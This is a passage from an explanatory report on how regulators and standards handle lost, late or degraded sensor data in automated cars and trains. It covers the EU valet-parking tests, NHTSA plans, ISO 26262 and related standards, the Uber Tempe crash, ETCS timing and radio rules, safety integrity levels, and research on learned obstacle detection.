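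In-service reporting covers some of the same faults. An August 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists loss of redundancy, hardware failures that prevent the system from performing the whole driving task, and reduced computing capability. An overloaded computer that delays observations might be reportable, but a half-second camera outage that the car handles might not be, so manufacturers have to keep their own count of short outages.

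Another gap is that manufacturers need not report a car that completes its fallback but stops in an unsafe place, according to the rationale for a proposal by the engineering society SAE, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

### Disconnecting a sensor in a car park

The European Union has rules for driverless vehicles in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Its recitals mention safety management, traffic scenarios, the assessment of virtual toolchains and reports from vehicles in use. The regulation also gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. This resembles the invented target in the previous section, but it covers deaths from every cause, so missing and late observations could account for only part of it.

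The small-series scheme for these vehicles limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares the way for unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, which park themselves at up to 30 kilometres an hour. It entered into force on 24 March 2026 and contains some of the most specific official tests for lost sensor data:

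| Test | What the tester does while the car is driving | Closest kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor occlusion | Covers the sensors that watch the car's path, then uncovers them | Data keep arriving but show nothing useful |
| Sensor failure | Interrupts a sensor's data connection | Permanent dropout of one sensor |
| Wireless failure | Interrupts the signal from the car park's equipment | An outage that becomes permanent |
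| Failure within the vehicle | Disables a system that automated parking needs | Depends on the system |

These tests have a fixed procedure but no fixed threshold, because the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. They don't specify how long an outage lasts, when it starts or how many times to repeat the test. One successful run would support a lower bound of only 5% on the success rate at 95% confidence. The sensor-failure test also ends with the sensor still disconnected, so it doesn't show how a history-dependent policy behaves when fresh readings return.

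None of the listed procedures specifically delays a sensor's data. The authority can request further scenarios, so it could ask for a test that cuts the connection for half a second, restores it, and then slows it down.

The regulation explicitly tolerates one kind of short fault. If a brief position error makes the car wrongly appear to have left its permitted area, the car can continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside, without first completing a fallback stop.

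These tests are much easier to pass at low speed than at motorway speed. If a car takes half a second to detect a lost sensor and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it stops within 13 metres from 30 kilometres an hour but needs 91 metres from 90 kilometres an hour.

### Plans for tests in the United States

The US regulator, NHTSA, wants binding tests of what automated cars can do. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency would ask the public and industry to help identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. He aims to finish the rules before the end of President Trump's term. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links the plan to incidents where automated cars drove through construction zones or failed to stop for school buses.

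A car could pass tests of these situations with every sensor working and still fail them during an outage. NHTSA would have to repeat some of the tests with missing or late observations to measure how well the car tolerates them.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a public consultation on 31 July 2026, which is due to run for a year. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, safety management systems and advanced methods of testing among the possible chapters. The United States may therefore have objective tests in its binding rules and safety cases in its voluntary guidance.

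In the meantime, it relies partly on incident reports. NHTSA (2026) has asked to extend its incident reporting for three years, for both automated driving and driver-assistance systems. Like California's disengagement reports, these reports are likely to omit outages that cause no incident.

### Five standards, five questions

Manufacturers also use technical standards to organise their evidence. The standards overlap, but each has a different central question:

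| Standard | Central question | Example with a front camera |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Can a fault in the electronics or software cause harm? | A loose connector cuts off the images |
| ISO 21448 | Can the car cause harm when nothing is broken? | Low sun blinds a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Are the parts that use AI safe enough? | The training data contained no long outages |
| UL 4600 | Is the whole safety argument complete and well supported? | The argument overlooks repeated outages |
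| ISO/PAS 34506:2026 | Can the simulator be trusted? | The simulated camera recovers faster than the real one |

ISO 26262 is the closest to the tests described so far because it recommends fault injection to check that safety mechanisms work. It also uses the fault-tolerant time interval, the time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car has to detect and respond to the fault within this interval.

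In the section on tolerance curves, the car follower with a 30-metre gap at 25 metres per second could start braking at most 1.1 seconds late. If the software takes 0.5 seconds to detect a lost sensor, it has 0.6 seconds left to start braking. A detector that waits for a full second without data would leave only 0.1 seconds.

For the most safety-critical functions, ISO 26262 targets fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour from random hardware faults. A camera that drops out once every 100 hours fails at a million times that rate. The standard can still allow such a camera if another part of the system keeps nearly all of the dropouts from becoming dangerous.

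Low sun falls under ISO 21448 because the camera is working as designed. Fault injection can imitate the loss of the camera image, but the manufacturer also has to find the conditions that cause it, such as a wet road reflecting the sun. For a history-dependent policy, the developer also has to show under ISO/PAS 8800 that the training data contained suitable outages and that the policy copes with outage patterns it did not train on.

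ISO/PAS 34506:2026 is the newest of the five. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as a framework for qualifying simulators by how they perform, how developers built them, and how testers use them. A simulator might reproduce braking distances accurately and still be unsuitable for dropout tests because its simulated camera never freezes. Qualification can support an application under Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

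### One line of a safety case

An assessor can't check a safety case claim such as "loss of the front camera for up to 2 seconds is tolerated" until the manufacturer has specified the vehicle, the conditions and what "tolerated" means.

The line also leaves open how often the camera may fail. Two outages of 1.9 seconds with one image between them would each be within the limit, but the policy would receive a single image in almost 4 seconds. Even after the camera recovers, a 16-step window at 10 images a second needs 1.6 seconds to refill. A more precise version would be:

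*On motorways, at up to 25 metres per second and with the radar working, the car keeps a gap of at least 2 metres during any front-camera outage of up to 2 seconds and for 30 seconds afterwards. Outages are at least 30 seconds apart.*

The invented car follower from the section on tolerance curves could not support this claim, because it had only one sensor and failed in 22 of 200 runs with a two-second outage. The claim therefore depends on the radar preventing such failures. The manufacturer also has to set a required success rate and run enough trials to support it, using the calculation in the previous section.

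Each part of the claim needs its own evidence:

| What the manufacturer has to show | Tests | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Outages are as short and infrequent as assumed | None can replace real driving | Arrival times of images, in different weather and traffic |
| The car notices the loss | Disconnect, freeze, cover and delay the camera on the real hardware | Detection times, missed faults and false alarms |
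| The car keeps its distance | Outages of 0 to 3 seconds in matched scenarios, with a sweep of starting times | Every failure, smallest gap and recovery time |
| The radar keeps working | Cut shared power supplies and cables | Wiring plans and logs of joint outages |
| The car handles a longer outage | Outages of 2.1 seconds, 5 seconds and unlimited length | Stopping distance and the response of traffic behind |
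| The simulator is accurate enough | Repeat selected outages on a track | Differences in braking, gaps and sensor recovery |

The 2.1-second test is important because the car can't know at the start of an outage how long it will last. If it waits 2 seconds before starting its fallback and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it travels 50 metres before braking and 78 metres while braking. The radar therefore has to support it for 128 metres and more than 8 seconds, rather than the 2 seconds in the claim. If the car starts the fallback after half a second, the distance falls to 91 metres, but it will brake for many outages that would have ended harmlessly.

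Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer can check some of these assumptions quickly. At one outage per 100 hours, the previous section's fleet of 10,000 cars would record about 137 outages a day, so the manufacturer would notice within a day or two if the rate doubled. Harmful events are too rare to check this way, so the manufacturer also needs to track more common warning signs, such as small gaps to the car ahead.

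The European Commission has tested two indicators of crash risk, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision, on US driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports using distance as a warning sign, although the data don't show whether it works equally well after a sensor outage.

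The safety case should also state in advance which findings would require withdrawing the claim, such as an outage rate higher than assumed, outages less than 30 seconds apart, or a single collision that the simulator can't reproduce.

### Uber's lost tracking history

An automated car can lose its record of past observations even when no sensor fails. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board described the car's behaviour in its 2019 report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

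The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 20 metres per second. The software then classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It repeatedly treated her as stationary or as moving along a neighbouring lane, although she was walking across the road.

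The effect resembles the memory error described in the section on simulation, where a missing observation erases everything the policy has gathered. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in two seconds, most of the width of a lane. A system can measure this movement from two seconds of positions, but not if it has just discarded them.

The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then about 23 metres away, roughly the distance it needed to stop if it braked hard immediately. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid reacting to false alarms, so the car did not start its planned slowdown until 0.2 seconds before impact.

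The lost history was only one of several causes. The Safety Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The software was not designed to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

A test that only dropped camera frames or radar readings might not have revealed the lost history, and sensor logs alone would have looked normal. A tester would have had to keep the measured positions correct, change the object's classification at different moments, and check whether its predicted path changed.

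Investigators could reconstruct these changes because Uber's software recorded the classifications. Such reconstruction is harder with an end-to-end system, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decision. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN drafting group consider whether such systems need their own requirements. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's concerns include limited insight into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty in finding the causes of accidents. Manufacturers could help investigators by recording a recurrent policy's memory state as well as the sensor readings.

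### Tesla's degraded cameras

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars and considered conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary.

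NHTSA investigated whether the system could detect when its cameras no longer gave a usable view, and whether it responded properly. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars because it was concerned that the system might fail to detect degraded visibility or warn the driver too late. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall but is not a finding that the cars are defective.

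A camera affected by glare keeps sending images, so training the policy to drive without a camera doesn't help if the fault detector classifies the camera as working. A covered lens, as in the European valet-parking test, is easier to detect than gradual glare because a black image differs from almost every normal one, while glare may hide only the part of the image that contains a pedestrian. A tester should increase the glare step by step and record when the policy's driving gets worse and when the detector reacts. If the detector reacts two seconds later than the driving gets worse, a car moving at 25 metres per second travels 50 metres before the fault is detected.

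### Safety cases or fixed tests

Car makers have argued that safety cases are too subjective for US law. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most vehicles sold in the United States, points out that US vehicle standards must be objective and measurable. It objects that the Global Technical Regulation sets requirements for companies' internal processes, which depend on the judgement of the people involved. It also says the regulation gives no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so testing could continue indefinitely. The Alliance still supported adopting the regulation as a first step.

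Morrison similarly wants standards under which a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". A dropout test could meet this aim by specifying the speed, the gap, the braking of the car ahead, the start and length of the outage, and the smallest permitted gap. Any competent laboratory could then repeat the test, and a small company would not need a long argument to persuade an assessor.

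Developers can prepare a policy for a published test, just as the most accurate tokamak policy had trained on the exact set of broken sensors in its test. A car could pass with a two-second outage at the published moment and fail with a shorter one that starts half a second later. In the pedestrian example, only 55 of 4,000 single outages led to a collision, so a short list of fixed tests could easily include none of them.

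A regulator can keep developers from training for a few known cases by publishing the pass criterion and the range of outages, then drawing the starting times and lengths at random on the day of the test. The test would still be objective, but it would not show how often outages occur in service or whether they cluster in heavy traffic. Those questions require fault records and an argument that connects them to the test results, which a safety case provides.

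One weakness of safety cases is that the manufacturer chooses the evidence and writes the argument. An assessor who doesn't ask about repeated outages may approve a vague claim about the camera. Confirmatory tests help, especially if the assessor chooses the faults without telling the manufacturer beforehand.

The Alliance also criticises a clause under which the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because the clause makes no allowance for blocked sensors or the limits of physics. It would prefer a standard based on unreasonable risk. Under that standard, a manufacturer could argue that a very rare collision caused by dropout is acceptable, but the argument would again depend on estimated fault rates and an assessor's judgement. The car makers' two requests therefore conflict.

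China is adding more detailed requirements to the UN approach. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a car with conditional automation must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside if a human doesn't take over when required. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A car that has lost its front camera would have to work out which of these manoeuvres it can still perform.

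Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that approval under the EU's 2022 regulation never resolves the uncertainty about automated cars and leaves much of it to monitoring after they are on sale, which makes the public part of an experiment. For sensor faults, some of this is unavoidable, since a manufacturer can't measure rare outages across all roads and seasons before selling any cars. But the manufacturer can limit the risk by starting with a small fleet at low speeds and expanding only when the recorded outages match those in its safety case.

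## Approval of trains

Railways had rules for missing and late data long before anyone proposed driving trains with neural networks. Most automated trains use one system to drive and another to brake if the train goes too fast or too far. A learned controller needs much less safety evidence if the braking system can stop the train when the controller makes a mistake.

### Driving and protection

Automatic train operation accelerates the train, follows the timetable and stops at platforms. Train protection calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time, and brakes if the train exceeds it. The European standard for train protection is the European Train Control System (ETCS). The ERTMS Users Group's engineering guideline *Overall ETCS* (2024) lists separate specifications for ETCS and automatic operation.

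Under ETCS, a train has a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a fixed point. Suppose a train travelling at 40 metres per second (144 kilometres an hour) has to stop at the end of its authority. If a learned driving policy brakes at 0.6 metres per second squared, the train needs 1,333 metres to stop. If the policy's position input is 5 seconds late, it starts braking 200 metres too late, with only 1,133 metres left, and at the same braking rate the train would overrun by 200 metres.

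Suppose the protection system can rely on braking at 0.8 metres per second squared, and allows one second for the brakes to respond and 55 metres for position error. It needs 1,095 metres to stop the train from full speed, so it doesn't intervene at first. About four seconds later, when the train has slowed to 37.5 metres per second, the remaining distance equals the distance the system needs, and it takes over. The train stops in time, but the stop is uncomfortable for passengers and they may arrive late.

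The policy can cause an accident of this kind only if it makes a dangerous mistake while the protection system isn't working. Suppose the policy would overrun once in 1,000 hours, and the protection system has an undetected fault for one hour in 100 million. If the two are independent, accidents happen at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹¹ per hour. The developer can support the overrun rate with about 3,000 hours without an intervention, by the rule of three from the section on safety claims. One train running continuously would take four months to do this.

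The weak point is the assumption that the policy and the protection system fail independently. If both calculate the train's position from the same wheel sensors, a slipping wheel can cause errors in both at once. A slippery rail can also make the policy miscalculate its braking while reducing the braking force that the protection system relies on. The developer therefore has to test the two systems together in these conditions.

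### Obstacles on the line

ETCS enforces the limits it receives from the signalling system, but the signalling system doesn't detect a fallen tree or a person on the track. A driver can watch for obstacles while the train runs automatically. Many driverless metros keep people off the track with fences and platform doors, but a driverless train on an open line with level crossings needs a system to detect obstacles in the driver's place. If that system is a learned detector and it misses a tree, ETCS doesn't stop the train, because the train is within its speed limit and movement authority.

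With emergency braking at 1 metre per second squared, a train travelling at 40 metres per second needs 800 metres to stop. If the camera fails for two seconds just as an obstacle comes into view, the train travels another 80 metres before it can react, which adds 10% to the total. At 10 metres per second, the train needs 50 metres to stop, and the same outage adds 20 metres, or 40%. A slow train therefore doesn't necessarily tolerate a longer outage if its detector has a short range.

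Such an outage is more likely to coincide with an obstacle if the two have common causes. Suppose an obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours and the camera has a two-second outage once in 100 hours. If they are independent, an obstacle appears during an outage at a rate of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But a storm can bring down trees and also blind the camera with rain. If the camera is a hundred times as likely to be out when an obstacle appears, the rate rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. These rates cover only brief outages. They don't include failures to recognise an obstacle, which may occur even when the detector receives every image.

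### Position between beacons

ETCS treats the train's position as a range that widens as the train moves away from its last reference point. The reference points are beacons in the track, called balises, usually installed in groups. According to UNISIG's *Performance Requirements for Interoperability* (2023), a specification from a group of signalling manufacturers, the error in a measured distance *s* must not exceed

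±(5 m + 5% of *s*)

The limit is 10 metres when the train is 100 metres past a beacon, 55 metres at one kilometre and 105 metres at two. The range shrinks again when the train passes the next beacon. The on-board equipment must also calculate a safe range when it malfunctions. This matters on slippery rails, where a wheel that slips for a few seconds can produce a larger error than the formula allows.

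A missing beacon is easy to recognise because the train has data on where it should be. *Linking information*, a glossary entry from the EU Agency for Railways (ERA), describes these data, which give the distance between beacon groups and the action to take if the train doesn't detect a group within set limits. If the next group is one kilometre away and its location is exact, the formula above implies that the train should detect it when its own measurement is between 948 and 1,058 metres. Beyond 1,058 metres, even the largest permitted error cannot explain the missing group. The railway chooses the reaction in advance, which can range from none to emergency braking.

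The position range is safe only if the train resets it correctly. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Transport, when a train without linking data passes a new beacon group, it treats the distance it measured as exact, shifts its other location data accordingly and resets the range.

Suppose a train's authority ends 3,000 metres from the first group, and the second group is 1,000 metres from the first. If the train has measured only 960 metres when it reaches the second group, it would place the end of its authority 2,040 metres ahead, when the true distance is 2,000. If the range has shrunk to a few metres, it no longer covers this 40-metre error. Linking data gives the train the true distance between the groups, and the office says the reset is then safe. A learned policy's memory can likewise keep old errors after fresh readings return.

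Satellite positioning and other new sensors would change this pattern. At present, the range grows until the train reaches the next reference point. *Operational requirements and system capabilities of an ASTP system* (2025), a document from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research programme, contrasts this with a range that the train would calculate at any time for an absolute position. Such a range could widen in a tunnel and narrow again at the exit without a beacon. A tester would then need to check whether it widens quickly enough when the satellite signal deteriorates.

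### A position that is five seconds old

The on-board equipment measures distance continuously, but the control centre, called a radio block centre, depends on position reports sent by radio. The position in a report may be up to one second old when the train starts to send it, and a short message may then take half a second to arrive. At 40 metres per second, the train travels 60 metres in those 1.5 seconds.

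Suppose the latest position at the control centre is 5 seconds old. At a steady 40 metres per second, the train has travelled 200 metres since then. The speed in the report may also be wrong. UNISIG's limit for the speed error is 2 kilometres an hour below 30 kilometres an hour, rising in a straight line to 12 at 500. At 144 kilometres an hour, this gives

2 + 10 × (144 − 30)/(500 − 30) = 4.4 km/h, or 1.2 m/s

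Over 5 seconds, the speed error adds about 6 metres of uncertainty in each direction. The train may also have changed speed. If it can accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared and brake at up to 1, it may be up to another 6 metres further ahead or 12.5 metres further back.

| Age of the position | Shortest distance travelled since | Longest distance travelled since |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 38 m | 41 m |
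| 5 s | 181 m | 212 m |
| 10 s | 338 m | 437 m |

If the train sent its report one kilometre after a beacon, the reported position was already uncertain by 55 metres in either direction. The front of the train is therefore between 126 and 267 metres beyond that position.

Holding the last value can be safe on a railway. A system that spaces trains by their reported positions can treat the last known position of one train's rear as the limit for the train behind. The train in front has normally moved on since then, so the true gap is larger than the calculated one, unless that train has rolled back or lost a carriage. For the car follower, the true gap may be smaller than the calculated one.

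An engineer can calculate the table without test runs, and it holds for every scenario in which the speed error and acceleration stay within their limits. A learned policy's tolerance curve covers only the scenarios, ages and policy version tested.

However, the calculated range shows only where the train can be. A policy may receive the correct range and still brake too late, and only a closed-loop test would reveal this. The two methods work well together if the protection system uses the calculated range however old the observation is, while the learned policy drives only up to the observation age at which it has passed its tests.

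### Lost, late and repeated messages

EN 50159, the European standard for safe communication between railway systems, lists ways that messages can go wrong and requires the designer to provide a defence against each.

| What can happen to a message | Typical defence |
|---|---|
| It disappears | Sequence number and timeout |
| It arrives late | Timestamp and timeout |
| It arrives twice | Sequence number or timestamp |
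| It arrives in the wrong order | Sequence number or timestamp |
| Its content changes | Safety code, a form of checksum |
| It comes from the wrong sender | Sender identification or cryptography |

UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023) deals with message corruption, insertion, deletion and masquerade, in which a false message is taken for a genuine one. For links between control centres, UNISIG's *RBC-RBC Safe Communication Interface* (2023) includes triple time stamping, which can limit the age of a message even if the centres' clocks don't agree.

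In this method, each message carries its own sending time, the sending time of the last message received from the other side, and the time that message arrived. Suppose centre A sends a message when its clock reads 10.0 seconds. Centre B receives it at 73.2 on its own clock and replies at 73.5. The reply reaches A at 10.9. The exchange took 0.9 seconds, and B waited 0.3 seconds before replying, so the two journeys together took 0.6 seconds. The reply therefore can't be more than 0.6 seconds old, even though the clocks differ by more than a minute.

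For a learned policy that takes the age of its latest observation as an input, the same calculation could give an upper limit on that age in real operation. It wouldn't detect a frozen camera, because EN 50159 covers communication between systems and not the measurements themselves.

### When radio contact ends

If a train stops receiving messages, it keeps its last movement authority. It can continue to the end of that authority, where the protection system stops it, so losing a message that would have extended the authority only delays the train. The danger comes from losing a message that shortens the authority or orders an emergency stop.

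ETCS limits this danger with a timer. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT* defines the timer's value as the longest time a train can go without a safe message from the radio block centre before it reacts. Each country sets its own value and reaction, which can be a train trip, where the emergency brake stops the train.

The radio network is usually GSM-R, a railway version of the GSM mobile phone standard. UNISIG's *GSM-R Interfaces; Class 1 Requirements* (2005) set the performance that ETCS needs from it, and UNISIG's *GSM-R Interfaces; Bearer Service Requirements* (2022) revised the figures. ERA's *GSM-R Quality of service for ETCS Level 2/3* says that the revised version applies.

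| | 2005 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of a short message | At most 0.5 s in 99% of cases | Same |
| Time to connect | At most 10 s | At most 10 s in 99% of cases |
| Lost connections | At most 1 in 100 hours | Same |
| Periods of interference | Under 1 s in 99% of cases | Not in the summary of requirements |
| Authorities that take over 12 s to arrive | Not in the summary of requirements | At most 1 in 100 hours |
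| Recommended minimum for the contact timer | 41 s | 38.5 s |

The figures in the table are for connections that reserve a channel for each train. The 2022 version also covers packet data, in which trains share capacity. With packet data, a message and its acknowledgement together may take 2.6 to 3.5 seconds in 99% of cases, depending on message size. A train moving at 40 metres per second travels 140 metres in 3.5 seconds.

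A 41-second timer would be very long for a car. At 40 metres per second, the train travels 1,640 metres before it reacts to the loss of contact. When contact is working, an emergency stop can normally start within 1.5 seconds, or 60 metres, with half a second for the radio and one second for the on-board equipment. The long timer is acceptable because the signalling system reserves the track ahead for the train, so a control centre seldom needs to withdraw an authority.

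The timer's minimum of 41 seconds comes from a calculation about train delays. According to the 2005 version, it takes at least 27 seconds to notice a lost connection and set up a new one. Lost contact is allowed to delay trains by more than five minutes at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, or about once in 3,700 hours. The radio network loses a connection up to once in 100 hours, which is far too often if every loss causes such a delay. A timer of at least 41 seconds gives the train time for a second attempt to reconnect. Assuming that an attempt fails 1% of the time, UNISIG multiplies the rate of lost connections by this failure rate and gets 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴ delays an hour, or one in 10,000 hours.

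This multiplication assumes that whatever breaks the connection doesn't also prevent the train from reconnecting. If one loss in 20 comes from a failed radio mast that blocks both attempts, these losses alone cause a delay once every 2,000 hours, and the network misses its target.

A tester can use the 2005 limits on interference to set up a simulation, but more than one fault model fits them. At least 99% of the periods between interference must last more than 7 seconds, and 95% more than 20. In the two-state model, interruptions must therefore be at least 12 minutes apart on average. They can last 0.22 seconds on average, so the radio fails 0.03% of the time.

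Suppose a train enters a new radio cell every 100 seconds and loses contact for 0.3 seconds each time, about as long as UNISIG expects a handover to take. This pattern also meets the limits, although the radio fails for 0.3% of the time, ten times as much. The interruptions also happen at particular places on the line, so a train may lose contact at the same signal on every trip. UNISIG's design rule is therefore that handovers should not happen where the train needs data with little delay.

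The 2022 version instead measures whether an authority arrives within 12 seconds, which is closer to what matters for the train. Its reference test sends one authority every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour, so at most about one in 18,000 may arrive too late.

Europe is preparing FRMCS, a 5G-based successor to GSM-R, and the 2023 ETCS performance requirements already cover connections to it. iTecSpec's *Performance requirements for main line*, which reproduces requirements for rail communication over 5G, classifies the control of driverless trains as "very critical" data. The requirement for operational voice calls is a delay of at most 100 milliseconds and a reliability of 99.9%.

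### Hazard rates and safety integrity levels

Three European standards cover most of the safety evidence for railway control systems. EN 50126 describes how to identify hazards, decide how much risk is tolerable and manage safety from design to disposal. EN 50716 covers software and replaced EN 50128, which appears in older projects such as openETCS, an attempt to develop open-source ETCS software. EN 50129 covers safety-related electronics for signalling and specifies what their safety case must contain.

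The tolerable hazard rate is the highest rate at which a function may enter a dangerous state. For train protection, the dangerous state could be that the train is able to pass the end of its authority without braking. The rate determines the function's safety integrity level, or SIL:

| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|
| SIL 4 | From 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | From 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
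| SIL 2 | From 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | From 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Engineers can calculate how often hardware fails at random, but software errors are systematic: the same input in the same state always causes the same error. For software, the safety integrity level (SIL) therefore determines which development methods, reviews and tests the developer has to use. Demonstrating SIL 4 by testing alone would take at least 300 million failure-free hours.

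Neural networks fit badly into this scheme because an engineer can trace a line of conventional braking code to the requirement it fulfils, but can't do the same for one of a million weights. A learned driving policy can largely avoid the problem if the protection system catches its errors, since the policy may then need only "basic integrity", the category below SIL 1. An obstacle detector on a driverless train has no such system to catch its errors, so its developer has to justify a tolerable hazard rate for the detector itself.

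### Research on learned obstacle detection

The German project safe.trAIn aimed to build a safety case for a driverless regional train that detects obstacles with machine learning. A 2023 paper from the project, *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance of ML-based Systems in the Railway Domain*, describes safety for driverless trains in complex scenarios on open lines as "still unsolved in general". It proposes a development process in which engineers repeat the safety assessment as they update the learned parts.

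*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies its method to one safe.trAIn component, a network that marks which pixels in a camera image belong to the track. The method starts with a known weakness of machine learning, turns it into goals and then into requirements that engineers can verify, and collects evidence for each requirement.

The same steps could deal with old images. If the camera freezes for one second while the train is travelling at 40 metres per second, the network may mark the track perfectly in an image taken 40 metres back. A test of its accuracy on single images would not detect this fault. A verifiable requirement could be that the system reports "unknown" instead of "clear" whenever its newest image is more than 0.3 seconds old. Testers would check this by freezing, dropping and delaying images on the train's own hardware.

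Redundancy is another approach. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, analyse a design for slow driverless freight trains in which a voter combines the results of three independent modules, each with two detection channels. They conclude that such a design can justify high confidence in obstacle detection even though neural networks make mistakes.

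Suppose the train may proceed only if all three modules report a clear track, and each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, all three miss about one obstacle in a billion. If 1% of each module's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as fog, they all miss about one in 100,000. The voter must also treat missing data from a module as a warning. If each module has one outage in 100 hours, the train then brakes about once every 33 hours for lack of data. A short grace period would avoid many of these stops, but the developer would have to show that the remaining modules are safe enough during that time.

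Comparing a system with a human driver may make approval simpler. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) point out that EU Regulation 402/2013 allows a simplified approach for computer vision if its functions and interfaces are "similar" to those of the driver it replaces. Few measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles had been published, so the paper provides 711 from controlled experiments that varied speed, obstacle size, colour contrast and train protection system. The experiments measured drivers' reaction times and distances from the obstacle.

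A human baseline would also give a limit for outages. If drivers took 2 seconds to react and a camera system took 0.5 seconds, the camera could be out for up to 1.5 seconds and the system would still react no later than a driver. But drivers in an experiment may be more alert than on an ordinary shift, and 711 measurements can't establish how often drivers miss an obstacle if misses are very rare. Even with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 0.4%. The comparison also has to cover what happens after the outage, because a driver who looked away and a policy with old images in its memory may then behave very differently.

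*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) analyzes the safety of a light rail system with front-mounted cameras, similar to the Berlin S-Bahn, but the system was hypothetical, which limited the testing. The publications discussed here offer methods, proposed designs and measurements of human drivers, but none documents an approved train whose safety depends on a learned function.
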